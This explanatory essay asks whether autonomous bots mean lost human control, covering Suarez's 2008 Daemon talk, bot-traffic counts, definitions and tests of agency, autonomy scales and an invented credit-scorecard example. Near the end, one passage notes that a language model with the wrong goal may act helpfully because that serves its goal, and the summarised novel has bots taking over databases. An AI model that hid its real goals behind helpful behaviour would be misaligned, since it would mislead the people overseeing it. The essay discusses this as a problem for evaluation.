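# Are Autonomous Software Bots a Loss of Human Control, or Ordinary Programs with Bugs?

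## What was claimed about bots, and what is the objection?

A bot is a program that runs on a network, gathers data and acts on it without a person approving each action. Search engines use bots to read web pages, banks use them to score loan applications, and criminals run them on other people's computers to send spam. Daniel Suarez (2008), a novelist and software consultant, argued in his public talk *Daemon* that people were already losing control of their society to programs like these. The opposing view is that bots are ordinary software, and that when one does harm, somebody made a mistake in writing it.

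The dispute depends on a few terms that both sides use loosely. A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. Its specification is a written or implied statement of what it should do, and a bug is a fault that makes it depart from that specification. A program that correctly follows a bad specification has a design error, not a bug. Programmers write many rules by hand, such as a lender's rule to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. In a machine-learned model, the rules come from data. The lender supplies records of past loans, including which ones were repaid, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's output fits the records. People choose the data and the procedure, but nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can easily read it.

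The word "autonomous" causes the most confusion because it has a weak and a strong sense. A program is autonomous in the weak sense if it acts without a person approving each step. Plenty of ordinary software does this, such as a toll system that bills drivers automatically. A program is autonomous in the strong sense if it also chooses or revises its own goals or methods.

### The talk of August 2008

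Suarez spoke on 8 August 2008 in San Francisco, in a lecture series of the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking. His day job was designing software for large companies, and he had published his novel *Daemon* himself under a pen name before a commercial publisher took it up. In the novel, a game designer dies, and a program he left behind finds the news of his death online and sets off a chain of other programs, which recruit helpers, kill people and take over corporate databases. *Webbots and Machinic Agency* (Johnston, 2012) traces the idea to a program for changing the weather in computer games, which Suarez had put online with an automatic payment system. Several years later he noticed that it had brought in a considerable sum, and he began to imagine what else a person could do that way after dying.

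The wording people quote from the talk comes from a summary on the foundation's website and may not be Suarez's own. Paul Saffo (2008), in *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon"*, posted the summary's opening lines under his byline eleven days after the event and linked to the rest as Peter Schwartz's summary. Johnston, a literary scholar, cites the recorded lecture, so his account is a useful check on the summary. The two accounts differ in emphasis on one important point.

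Suarez began with how much bots already did. One determined the credit score that decided a mortgage application. (The summary has "FICA", an American payroll tax, which must be an error for FICO, the credit score.) Bots gave out numbers and connected calls on the American directory line, collected highway tolls, read licence plates and reported drivers with outstanding violations. They also ran street cameras and tracked mobile phones, so they could monitor people who weren't using a computer. Businesses kept adding bots because they were useful. Johnston reports that Suarez thought society was pursuing "hyper-efficiency", and that bots suited this because they cost little to make and run and have few of the needs of the workers they replace.

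Suarez granted that bots were "at best narrow AI", meaning programs that perform one kind of task, but argued that, like parasites, they did not need to be smart to be dangerous. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks only a superhuman machine could threaten people, but it explains less well how bots spread. Parasites reproduce themselves, whereas a bank gets a second scoring program because someone there pays for one. Suarez also acknowledged that bots were not evolving on their own "yet".

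Suarez then described two dangers from the spread of bots. The first is despotism, in which automation would let a few people run society while the rest could no longer make "decisions of any consequence". Here the bots work exactly as their owners intend, and the problem is who owns them. The second danger is that nobody is in control. In the published summary, the worst case is that the only employee with the password to a company's bot dies, leaving the bot "autonomous". According to Johnston, Suarez thought this second danger was greater, with society running on autopilot in an environment where humans no longer have an adaptive advantage.

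The meaning of "autonomous" has shifted by this point. At the start of the summary, every bot is an autonomous program in the weak sense, but the bot with the lost password "becomes" autonomous only at the end. Its code has not changed, and it still performs the same task by the same methods. The only difference is that nobody can change its instructions any more, so people have lost control of a bot that is not autonomous in the strong sense.

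As a remedy, Suarez proposed a new internet "hard-coded with democratic values", starting with an encrypted network open only to verified humans. People would also need tools for spotting bots in the physical world, help from a few "tame" bots, and some luck.

Early critics mostly disputed Suarez's history and his pessimism. An anonymous commenter on Soob's *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2008), a blog post about the talk, had watched the whole recording and complained that Suarez assumed "an inordinate amount of decision-making prowess" in society before bots. The complaint seems fair, because people can only lose control they had, and a mortgage applicant who depended on a loan officer's private judgment did not have much. A reply to the novel, futurememes' *Daemon's bot-mediated reality* (2009), argued that countermeasures evolve in step with any new form of power. That may be true,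 but the post gives only examples of countermeasures and no reason to expect them in time.

### Stray's response

The most useful reply came from Jonathan Stray, in *Weak AI Will Win*, a post he wrote the day after the talk. Stray shared the worry but proposed a different mechanism. Automated systems already ruled the world, he wrote, because there was too much data for people to handle. Private property in London alone had an estimated 500,000 surveillance cameras in 2002, and no human being watched those screens. He doubted that bots were anywhere near copying and modifying themselves, which was "a lot to ask from a little Perl script" written by a programmer at a bank. (Perl is a programming language popular for small jobs.) He thought they evolved anyway, because their owners had strong reasons to make them slightly more efficient. If Google found a pattern that improved its predictions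 of clicks by a fraction of a percent, it earned millions of dollars. This fixes the weakness in the parasite comparison, because selection through budgets doesn't require self-copying code.

Stray also doubted the remedy. As he understood the plan, any bots on the new network would have to be open-source and vetted. But people can vet programs one at a time, and nobody can predict what all of them will do together. Suppose one bookshop's program always sets its price 1% below a rival's, and the rival's program always sets its price 30% above the first shop's. An inspector would approve either rule on its own. Together, they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.30, or about 1.29, in every round, so after ten rounds the book costs about twelve times what it did. Stray added that millions of small conveniences would lead people to hand control to software on the new network, as they had on the old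 one.

### Did bots become the majority?

One step in the argument can be checked. Suarez forecast that, at the growth rates of the time, bots would be "the majority users of the Net by 2010". Stray predicted more loosely that machine-to-machine traffic, such as stock-control systems placing orders, would pass human traffic within a few years. Later measurements match neither forecast exactly. They come from companies that protect or deliver websites. These companies count the visits or requests reaching their customers' sites and use signature and behaviour to classify each as human or automated.

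SiliconANGLE's *Incapsula Report* (2012) describes an early count, published in March 2012 by the security company Incapsula, in which bots made up 51% of website traffic. TechSpot gave the sample as 1,000 sites. Incapsula, later part of Imperva, repeated the count with much larger samples. The bot share rose in Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013) and fell below half in its *2015 Bot Traffic Report* (2015). The company explained the fall by saying that harmless bots such as search crawlers visit a site about equally often however popular it becomes, while human visits are concentrated on popular sites. Bots were narrowly ahead again in Imperva's *Bot Traffic Report 2016*, and they made 93.3% of visits to sites with ten or fewer human visitors a day, so the choice of sites can evidently decide whether bots are in the majority. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026*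 (2026) puts bots slightly ahead in both 2024 and 2025.

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, announced that bots had passed people in web traffic. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reported that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages. *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, pointed out that this figure covers only the pages themselves, and that the same Cloudflare dashboard showed all traffic to be about two-thirds human. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data for all requests, supports this objection. The figures differ because a person's browser also requests a page's images, fonts and scripts, often dozens of files, while many crawlers request only the text.

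| Period | Source | Unit counted | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2012 | Incapsula, via TechSpot | Traffic to 1,000 sites | 51% |
| 2013 | Imperva | 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites | 61.5% |
| 2015 | Imperva | 19 billion visits to 35,000 sites | 48.5% |
| 2016 | Imperva | 16.7 billion visits to 100,000 sites | 51.8% |
| 2024 | Imperva | Web traffic | 51% |
| 2025 | Imperva | Web traffic | 53% |
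| June 2026 | Cloudflare, via Osmonbekov | Requests for web pages | 57.5% |
| July to September 2026 | Cloudflare, via TechnologyChecker | All web requests | 35.5% |

Prince himself called the data "a bit messy", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026). In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Rynne Whitnah described the change as "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one", because crawlers and scrapers had long outnumbered people. The forecast was therefore fairly accurate for website visits, though counts that begin in 2012 cannot be used to tell whether bots were the majority by 2010. For all web requests, it was still wrong in autumn 2026.

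Even if bots produce most web traffic, that is poor evidence of lost control. The busiest bot in Imperva's 2016 sample fetched pages so that people could read them in Facebook's mobile app. David Belson's *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (2025) reports that Google's crawler made 4.5% of requests for web pages and all other AI bots together made 4.2%. The bots that most worried Suarez hardly appear in these counts, because programs that score mortgages or read licence plates don't need to visit websites.

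### The objection

The objection to Suarez is that bots are ordinary programs, however many of them there are. Every bot runs instructions that a person wrote, and some person or company owns it, pays for the computer it runs on and can switch it off. If a bot turns down a sound borrower or bills the wrong driver, either the code doesn't match its specification or somebody specified the wrong thing. Programmers tend to call either one a bug, and the remedy for either is to find the fault and correct it. On this view, people who speak of a takeover by bots are attributing to the programs a power that belongs to the people or companies using them.

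Jerry Kaplan (2016) takes a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the Carnegie Council. According to the Council's outline of the talk, machines "are not going to take over the world" and merely process large amounts of data and draw logical conclusions. Kaplan was speaking about AI in general, eight years after Suarez, and was not answering him. Stray took Suarez's side but shared one premise of the objection, writing that software for instant online loans "embodies the policies of the lender".

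This objection is strong for the loan bot and the toll bot, which have known owners and off switches. It holds even for botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that send spam and knock websites offline. As Johnston explains, a criminal called a "botherder" controls the botnet, so the computers are still under human control, though not their owners'. The objection is weaker for machine-learned models, because people wrote the training procedure but nobody wrote the resulting rule. It is also weaker for the two bookshops, where each program meets its specification and there is no faulty line to correct. An off switch may also be less useful than it seems, since a bank can shut down its scoring program only if it has another way to decide on loans.

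The objection does not answer the fear of despotism. If bots do exactly what their owners want, the few people who own the important ones have the power that Suarez feared.

### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether bots are agents (roughly, systems that act in pursuit of their own agenda), whether their failures are bugs, and whether people have lost control of them. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The corporate bot with the lost password can be out of control without having its own agenda. A billing program with a misplaced decimal point has a bug, but its owner can fix it within the hour and hasn't lost control. A despot's bots might be free of bugs and entirely under the despot's control, while everyone else has lost their say. A program that did pursue its own agenda might still stop whenever its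 owner pressed the switch.

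## What makes a program an autonomous agent?

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s, but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that it still has no standard definition and that even the leading AI companies differ. OpenAI applies it to systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic reserves it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A payroll program could arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

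That payroll program and a thermostat are the standard examples in this literature, and both are simple enough to check against every test. Suppose the payroll program starts itself on the last working day of the month. It reads a file of hours and pay rates, works out each person's pay and tax, writes a file of payments for the bank, and stops. The thermostat reads the room temperature all day and switches the heater on below 20°C and off above 21°C. (Modern thermostats do this with a small program, and old ones with a strip of metal that bends as it warms.) Both are autonomous in the weak sense, because nobody approves each step, but not in the strong sense, because neither chooses or revises its goals or methods.

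### Perceiving and acting

The best-known definition comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. They define an agent as anything one can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. A robot might sense with cameras and act with motors. They count software as sensing when it receives keystrokes, file contents or network packets, and as acting when it writes a file or displays something on a screen. In principle, a table listing what an agent does after every possible history of inputs could completely describe its behaviour, though the table would be short for a thermostat and enormous for a payroll program.

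Both examples therefore meet the definition, and so does all other software. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, noted that if "environment" means whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig more or less accept this. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They intend the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. That is a sensible position for people who teach engineers to design things, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how a bot differs from an ordinary program, because both are agents under this definition.

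Their separate account of autonomy is more selective. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives for itself. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. Evolution supplied her plan, and she cannot learn that it is failing. The payroll program and the thermostat likewise follow plans supplied in advance and cannot learn from failure. A thermostat that learned when people usually came home, and warmed the house beforehand, would have a little autonomy by this standard. The standard resembles the strong sense of "autonomous", but it covers only an agent's methods, not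 its choice of goals. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) still uses this criterion, adding "learning processes" to the agent's own percepts.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, of the University of Memphis, wanted an answer for colleagues who kept saying that agents sounded just like computer programs. They reviewed ten definitions then in use and tested several of them against a payroll program. IBM's definition required "some degree of independence or autonomy", and they wondered whether a payroll program would qualify if it started itself on a certain day of the month.

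By their own definition, an autonomous agent is a system within an environment, and part of it, that senses the environment and acts on it over time. It must have "its own agenda" and act "so as to" change what it will sense later. Franklin (1997) later explained each part of this definition at more length in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*.

Whether a system is an agent depends on its environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a dark room. A single number, the temperature, describes the thermostat's entire environment. The payroll program's environment would be the company's files.

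The payroll program can be said to sense and act if reading a file counts as sensing and writing one counts as acting. Franklin resisted even this, arguing that the user acts when a program produces pay cheques, just as the carpenter acts when a hammer moves a nail. The comparison is convincing when a clerk presses a button to start the run, but much less so when the program starts itself with nobody at the keyboard.

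A program can easily meet the condition of having "its own agenda," because a designer may supply that agenda. Every agent needs some source of motivation, which Franklin called a drive. The thermostat's only drive is to keep the temperature within a range, and its maker wired that in. Franklin's group also built Virtual Mattie, a clerical program that read email and sent out seminar announcements, and explicitly gave it about six drives. A program can therefore be an autonomous agent without having chosen any of its agenda or being autonomous in the strong sense.

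The payroll program fails the two remaining conditions. It does not act over time because, as Franklin and Graesser put it, it "runs once and then goes into a coma" until something calls it again. Its output also would not normally affect what it senses later. The thermostat meets both conditions. It runs continuously in a feedback loop. When it switches on the heater, the room warms, and the sensor's new reading determines what the thermostat does next. Franklin and Graesser thought that one or both of these conditions would rule out most ordinary programs, whatever their task. They said that a spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, but one that monitored a person's typing and corrected mistakes as they occurred might well be.

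Neither the condition about running over time nor the one about feedback draws a sharp line between a thermostat and a payroll program. A thermostat with a chip in it may be idle for most of every minute, so it differs from the payroll program only in how long it waits between runs. Many payroll programs also keep running totals for the tax year, so what they write in May becomes part of what they read in June. The phrase "so as to" still separates the two, because the thermostat switches on the heater to change its later readings, while the payroll program's totals are a by-product of paying people. The feedback condition is therefore more useful for judging bots, provided the feedback is related to the program's purpose. Franklin and Graesser expected problems of this kind and wrote that their definition "must fail around the edges".

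They also accepted that their definition includes thermostats and bacteria, and that the resulting class was too large to be useful on its own, so they sorted agents by further properties.

| Property | Meaning | Does every agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds in good time to changes in the environment | Yes |
| Autonomous | Controls its own actions | Yes |
| Goal-oriented | Does more than respond to the environment | Yes |
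| Temporally continuous | Runs as a continuous process | Yes |
| Communicative | Communicates with other agents, perhaps including people | No |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour because of past experience | No |
| Mobile | Can move itself from one machine to another | No |
| Flexible | Acts without a script | No |
| Character | Has a believable personality and emotional state | No |

The third row is hard to reconcile with counting a thermostat as an agent, since a thermostat only responds to its environment. Franklin's later account of drives reduces the conflict by placing the goal in the wiring, but then "goal-oriented" excludes very little. The optional properties matter more for the dispute about bots. A learning agent may come to behave in ways its programmer did not specify, and Franklin and Graesser noted that the user of a mobile agent on the internet might be unable to call it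 back. They listed computer viruses as one of the main classes of software agent.

### Which description predicts better?

Another way to identify agents is to compare ways of predicting what a thing will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three in *True Believers* (1981). From the physical stance, one uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes the thing will do what its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts it will act accordingly. Someone playing a chess computer does this when she expects it to leave her knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it. She could not practically make that prediction by studying the computer's circuits.

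Dennett was writing about what it takes to have beliefs, but his idea also provides a test of agency. Under this test, a thing is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour better than knowing its mechanism does. Without that comparison, everything would pass. Dennett noted that one could say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already. The payroll program fails the test for much the same reason. Someone who knows the pay rates and tax rules can predict every line of its output, and gains nothing by adding that the program wants people to receive their money.

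Dennett called the thermostat a "degenerate" case of a system with beliefs, barely worth a moment's attention. He granted it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, and then withdrew most of that claim. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat.

Dennett argued that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. He was replying to the objection that the test depends on who is doing the predicting, since an engineer can predict a thermostat without the stance and a sufficiently clever Martian might predict people without it. A Martian who tracked every particle in a stockbroker's body could predict the finger movements that place an order, but would miss that the stockbroker could have placed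 the same order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a related condition. An animal may look for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* Bennett doubted that a physiological account would show what all these behaviours have in common. The thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

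Dennett's test doesn't specify how much better a prediction has to be. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns a similar comparison into a calculation. It describes a "device" by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal and the assumption that it usually takes one of the best available steps towards that goal. An observer starts with even odds and calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were a device (D) and if it were an agent (A). By Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, the probability that the system is an agent is then A / (A + D).

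They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible device rules determined each move based on the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. The table gives the results as negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability that it is an agent |
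|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Almost 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Over 99.9% |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

For the straight path, A is about 0.000012 and D is about 0.000000013. Both are small because any particular sequence of moves is improbable, but A is more than 900 times as large as D. A rule about turning explains the wall-following path far better than any of the four goals, even though an onlooker might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

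Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They judged the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to be closer to an agent. That network maps each board position to a move and need not look ahead. Even so, a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" takes a few words. The payroll program is a device by this test, because describing it by the goal of paying people what they are owed would mean setting out the pay rates and tax rules, and so writing the program again.

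The result depends on the goals and rules the observer considers. If "stay near a wall" had been on the list of goals, the wall-follower might have done better as an agent. The method also uses only what a system does, and a system can do the right thing by accident.

### Would it behave differently in a different world?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) illustrated that last problem with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions from the available information, if its actions had different effects on the world.

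Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gives the mouse a 70% chance of cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gives it a 30% chance. If an experimenter starts usually putting the cheese on the left, the percentages swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts going left once it has had enough trials to learn of the change. It would also switch if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice made it slip 75% of the time.

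Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned such experiments into a procedure for finding which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals behind them. They proved that the procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds to each change in the best possible way, which real animals and programs often don't do.

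The thermostat fails this test. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the wiring alone. When the room is cold, the thermostat will switch the cooler on and keep it on as the room gets colder. If its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most programs produced by reinforcement learning, in which a training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Training would have produced a different policy in a different world, so the training process counts as part of an agent. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the policy alone is generally not an agent.

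The payroll program gets the same result as the thermostat. Suppose the bank starts reading the amounts in the payment file as cents instead of dollars, so everyone receives a hundredth of their pay. The program will write the same kind of file next month unless its programmers change it, which they will once people complain. It therefore fails the test by itself but passes when considered together with its programmers. This test doesn't reproduce the distinction that Franklin and Graesser drew between the two examples.

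This supports the view that bots are ordinary programs, because it locates a simple bot's purpose in the people who made it. Stray's remark that loan software embodies the lender's policies fits this account. The support is weaker if a company's software retrains a model every night on the results of the model's own decisions, because that loop could adapt to changes in the world that no person had noticed. The model might still be a fixed rule between retrainings, but the system that adapts would now consist largely of software.

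Counting the creation process is a choice, and not everyone makes it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets out a rival approach in which the machine's history is irrelevant. The test is whether one can consistently interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a mathematical model of choosing actions without seeing the full situation. Even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences the world, though the influence then exists only in the interpretation.

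Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can avoid choices like these. They start from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They say that each condition depends on a prior decision by the observer. For example, an observer could draw a thermostat's boundary in several places, or say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, and they say that a formal proof is still to come. The question is still worth asking, because once people agree on whether "the thermostat" includes its designers, what it would do with a cooler attached is a matter of fact. Many disagreements about whether a bot is an agent may be disagreements about what to count as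 part of the bot.

### Agency in degrees

A common objection to such tests is that loose ones count thermostats as agents, while strict ones exclude cases that people care about. The tests above have both problems. Franklin and Graesser's definition covers a device with one sensor and a switch. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes a finished game-playing program that can beat almost any human, unless the process that created the program is included. An older definition, one of ten that Franklin and Graesser collected, was stricter still. It required action "in the real world", which excludes software altogether.

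The usual reply is that agency comes in degrees, so a thermostat can have very little of it. Dennett had already shown how this might work by imagining a thermostat with an eye that could recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone could tell it how cold it was, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. It could also choose its own fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms and more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat, but no single addition turns it into an agent.

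*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the idea of a spectrum of agency in AI to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who distinguished a weak and a stronger notion of agency in 1995. Bent proposes the word "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has five characteristics of an agent: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (roughly, staying consistent over time). Lassiter and Bent (2026) sorted existing measurements by these characteristics and found evaluation limited or inconsistent in places, so there may be no good way to measure how far a system has some of them.

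*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading autonomy alone to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely, and notes that the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. The framework itself adopts a recent scale for AI agents from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades autonomy by what is left for the user to do. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who makes the decisions and calls on the agent for help. At each higher level the user does less, becoming a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, an approver who signs off risky steps, and finally an observer who only monitors.

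Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. In their running example, the model, tools and research request are the same at every level of autonomy, and only the user's role changes. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. They wrote for systems that contain AI models, but the scale also suits simpler software. A payroll program that asks an accountant to approve unusual payments is at about the approver level. If the company removes that step, the program moves to the top level, although its arithmetic stays the same.

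A thermostat would also be near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, since its user mostly leaves it alone. It would be at the bottom of the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), where level 0, no autonomy, corresponds to hard-coding a task. The scales disagree because they use "autonomous" in different senses. Feng and colleagues grade how far a system works without its user, which is the weak sense. The scale that starts from hard-coded tasks is closer to the strong sense, because it also reflects how much the designer has settled in advance. Someone who calls a bot "highly autonomous" could mean either sense, so it helps to ask which.

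*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, and proposes grading systems separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect the world), goal complexity and generality. It profiles AlphaGo, two chatbots and Waymo's driverless cars this way. A thermostat would score well on autonomy, since it acts without step-by-step direction, and very low on the rest. Separate grades seem to handle such cases better than a single scale, because they show why a thermostat can meet a definition of agency without worrying anyone.

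Goals are harder to grade than autonomy, because a capable system can reach a goal without using its full ability, and a weak one can use all of its ability and still fail. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. By that standard, a poor chess program that uses all its skill to win is more goal-directed than a strong one that uses only part of its skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines the model's internals, because a system with the wrong goal may still behave helpfully if doing so serves that goal. This is a weakness of the tests that Dennett and Orseau and colleagues proposed, since both rely on behaviour alone. The weakness matters much more for a large machine-learned model than for a thermostat, whose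 mechanism anyone can inspect.

For ordinary bots, Franklin and Graesser's definition is the best default. It separates the two examples, and anyone who knows what a program reads and writes can apply it. The other tests help with narrower questions, such as whether a program has gone beyond its designer's instructions or whose purposes it serves.

| Test | What to check | Payroll program | Thermostat |
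|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, agency | Can one view it as perceiving and acting? | Yes | Yes |
| Russell and Norvig, autonomy | Does it rely on its own percepts more than on its designer's knowledge? | No | No |
| Franklin and Graesser | Does it act over time, on its own agenda, so as to affect what it later senses? | No | Yes |
| Dennett | Does treating it as a rational agent predict it better than its mechanism does? | No | Barely, if at all |
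| Orseau and colleagues | Does a goal explain its behaviour better than a rule does? | No | Borderline |
| Kenton and colleagues, program alone | Would it change its policy if its actions had different effects? | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, program and makers | Would they change the policy if its actions had different effects? | Yes | Yes |

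## Is a credit-scoring system an autonomous agent?

According to the published summary of Suarez's talk, a bot determined a mortgage applicant's credit score "and thus whether you got the loan". This leaves out the lending rule, which is a separate program from the score and usually has a different owner. Other companies supply the data, a scoring company writes the formula for the score, and the lender writes the rule that turns the score into an approval, a refusal or an interest rate.

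### One application, several owners

Suppose a woman in the United States asks her bank for a car loan. Her credit record begins with companies she already deals with. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), about 30,000 "furnishers", including lenders, debt collectors and public offices, voluntarily send records to three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), which hold information on about 200 million people. Each bureau groups into a file the records it believes belong to one person. The bureaus can't rely on Social Security numbers alone because many records have none or have one with a typing error, so they accept a mismatched number if the other details match well enough.

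The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax describes the next step. When a lender asks for a score, the credit bureau reduces the file to "attributes", such as whether the person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. A scoring formula turns these into a number. Most lenders use a formula from FICO, a separate company, though the credit bureaus have developed a rival called VantageScore. FICO's formula can therefore run on Equifax's server, using attributes that Equifax's programmers have calculated. The lender's program then compares the score with a cut-off and answers the applicant.

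| Part of the chain | Who writes or supplies it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Lenders, collectors, public offices | Whoever sent the record |
| Credit file | The bureau, with matching software | The bureau |
| Attributes | The bureau's programmers | The bureau |
| Scoring formula | FICO, or the bureaus for VantageScore | The company that wrote it |
| Cut-off and prices | The bank | The bank |

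Several companies also share the testing. FICO can check its formula against the records of past borrowers, but this won't reveal a mistake in code that a bureau writes later. The bank can check whether its own low-scoring customers defaulted more often, and it can change its cut-off score without asking FICO.

Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*, an essay by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, treats a score with a cut-off as ordinary automation, in which a rule replaces a banker's judgment. Authority over loans moved from bankers who knew their customers to the department that sets lending policy. He calls "The computer decided" a fallacy, because people determine what the automation decides. Bankers often used their discretion to help the well connected, so he doesn't claim that the old way was fairer. His account fits the chain above, though "people" here means staff at several organisations,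 none of whom considered this particular applicant.

### A scorecard with invented numbers

A scoring formula can be as simple as a table of points. To make one, a company applies logistic regression to the records of past borrowers. This statistical method finds the weights under which the actual repayments and defaults would have been most probable. The method works with odds. If 32 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, the odds of repayment are 32 to 1. The formula is:

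ln(odds of repayment) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here ln is the natural logarithm and a is a starting value. Each x is 1 if some statement about the borrower is true and 0 if it is false, and each b is the weight of that statement. Adding to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds, so a true statement with a weight of 0.693 doubles them, whatever else is true of the borrower.

The company then picks a scale. In this invented example, odds of 2 to 1 score 500, and each doubling of the odds adds 20 points. One unit of weight is therefore worth 20 ÷ 0.693, or about 28.85 points, and the score is 480 + 28.85 × ln(odds).

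| Statement (all numbers invented) | Effect on the odds | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 to 1 | 0.693 | 500 |
| No payment 60 days late in the past two years | × 8 | 2.079 | +60 |
| Card balances under 30% of their limits | × 4 | 1.386 | +40 |
| Oldest account more than five years old | × 2 | 0.693 | +20 |
| No application for credit in the past six months | × 1.41 | 0.347 | +10 |

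The car buyer has paid on time, has an eight-year-old account and hasn't applied for credit lately, but her cards are nearly full. She scores 500 + 60 + 20 + 10 = 590, which means the odds that she will repay are about 45 to 1, or a 2.2% chance of default. Her bank turns her down because it refuses anyone below 600. It charges 12% interest from 600 to 619 and 8% from 620 upwards, so with lower card balances she would have scored 630 and paid 8%. She would also have got the loan with a score of 590 if the bank had set its cut-off at 580.

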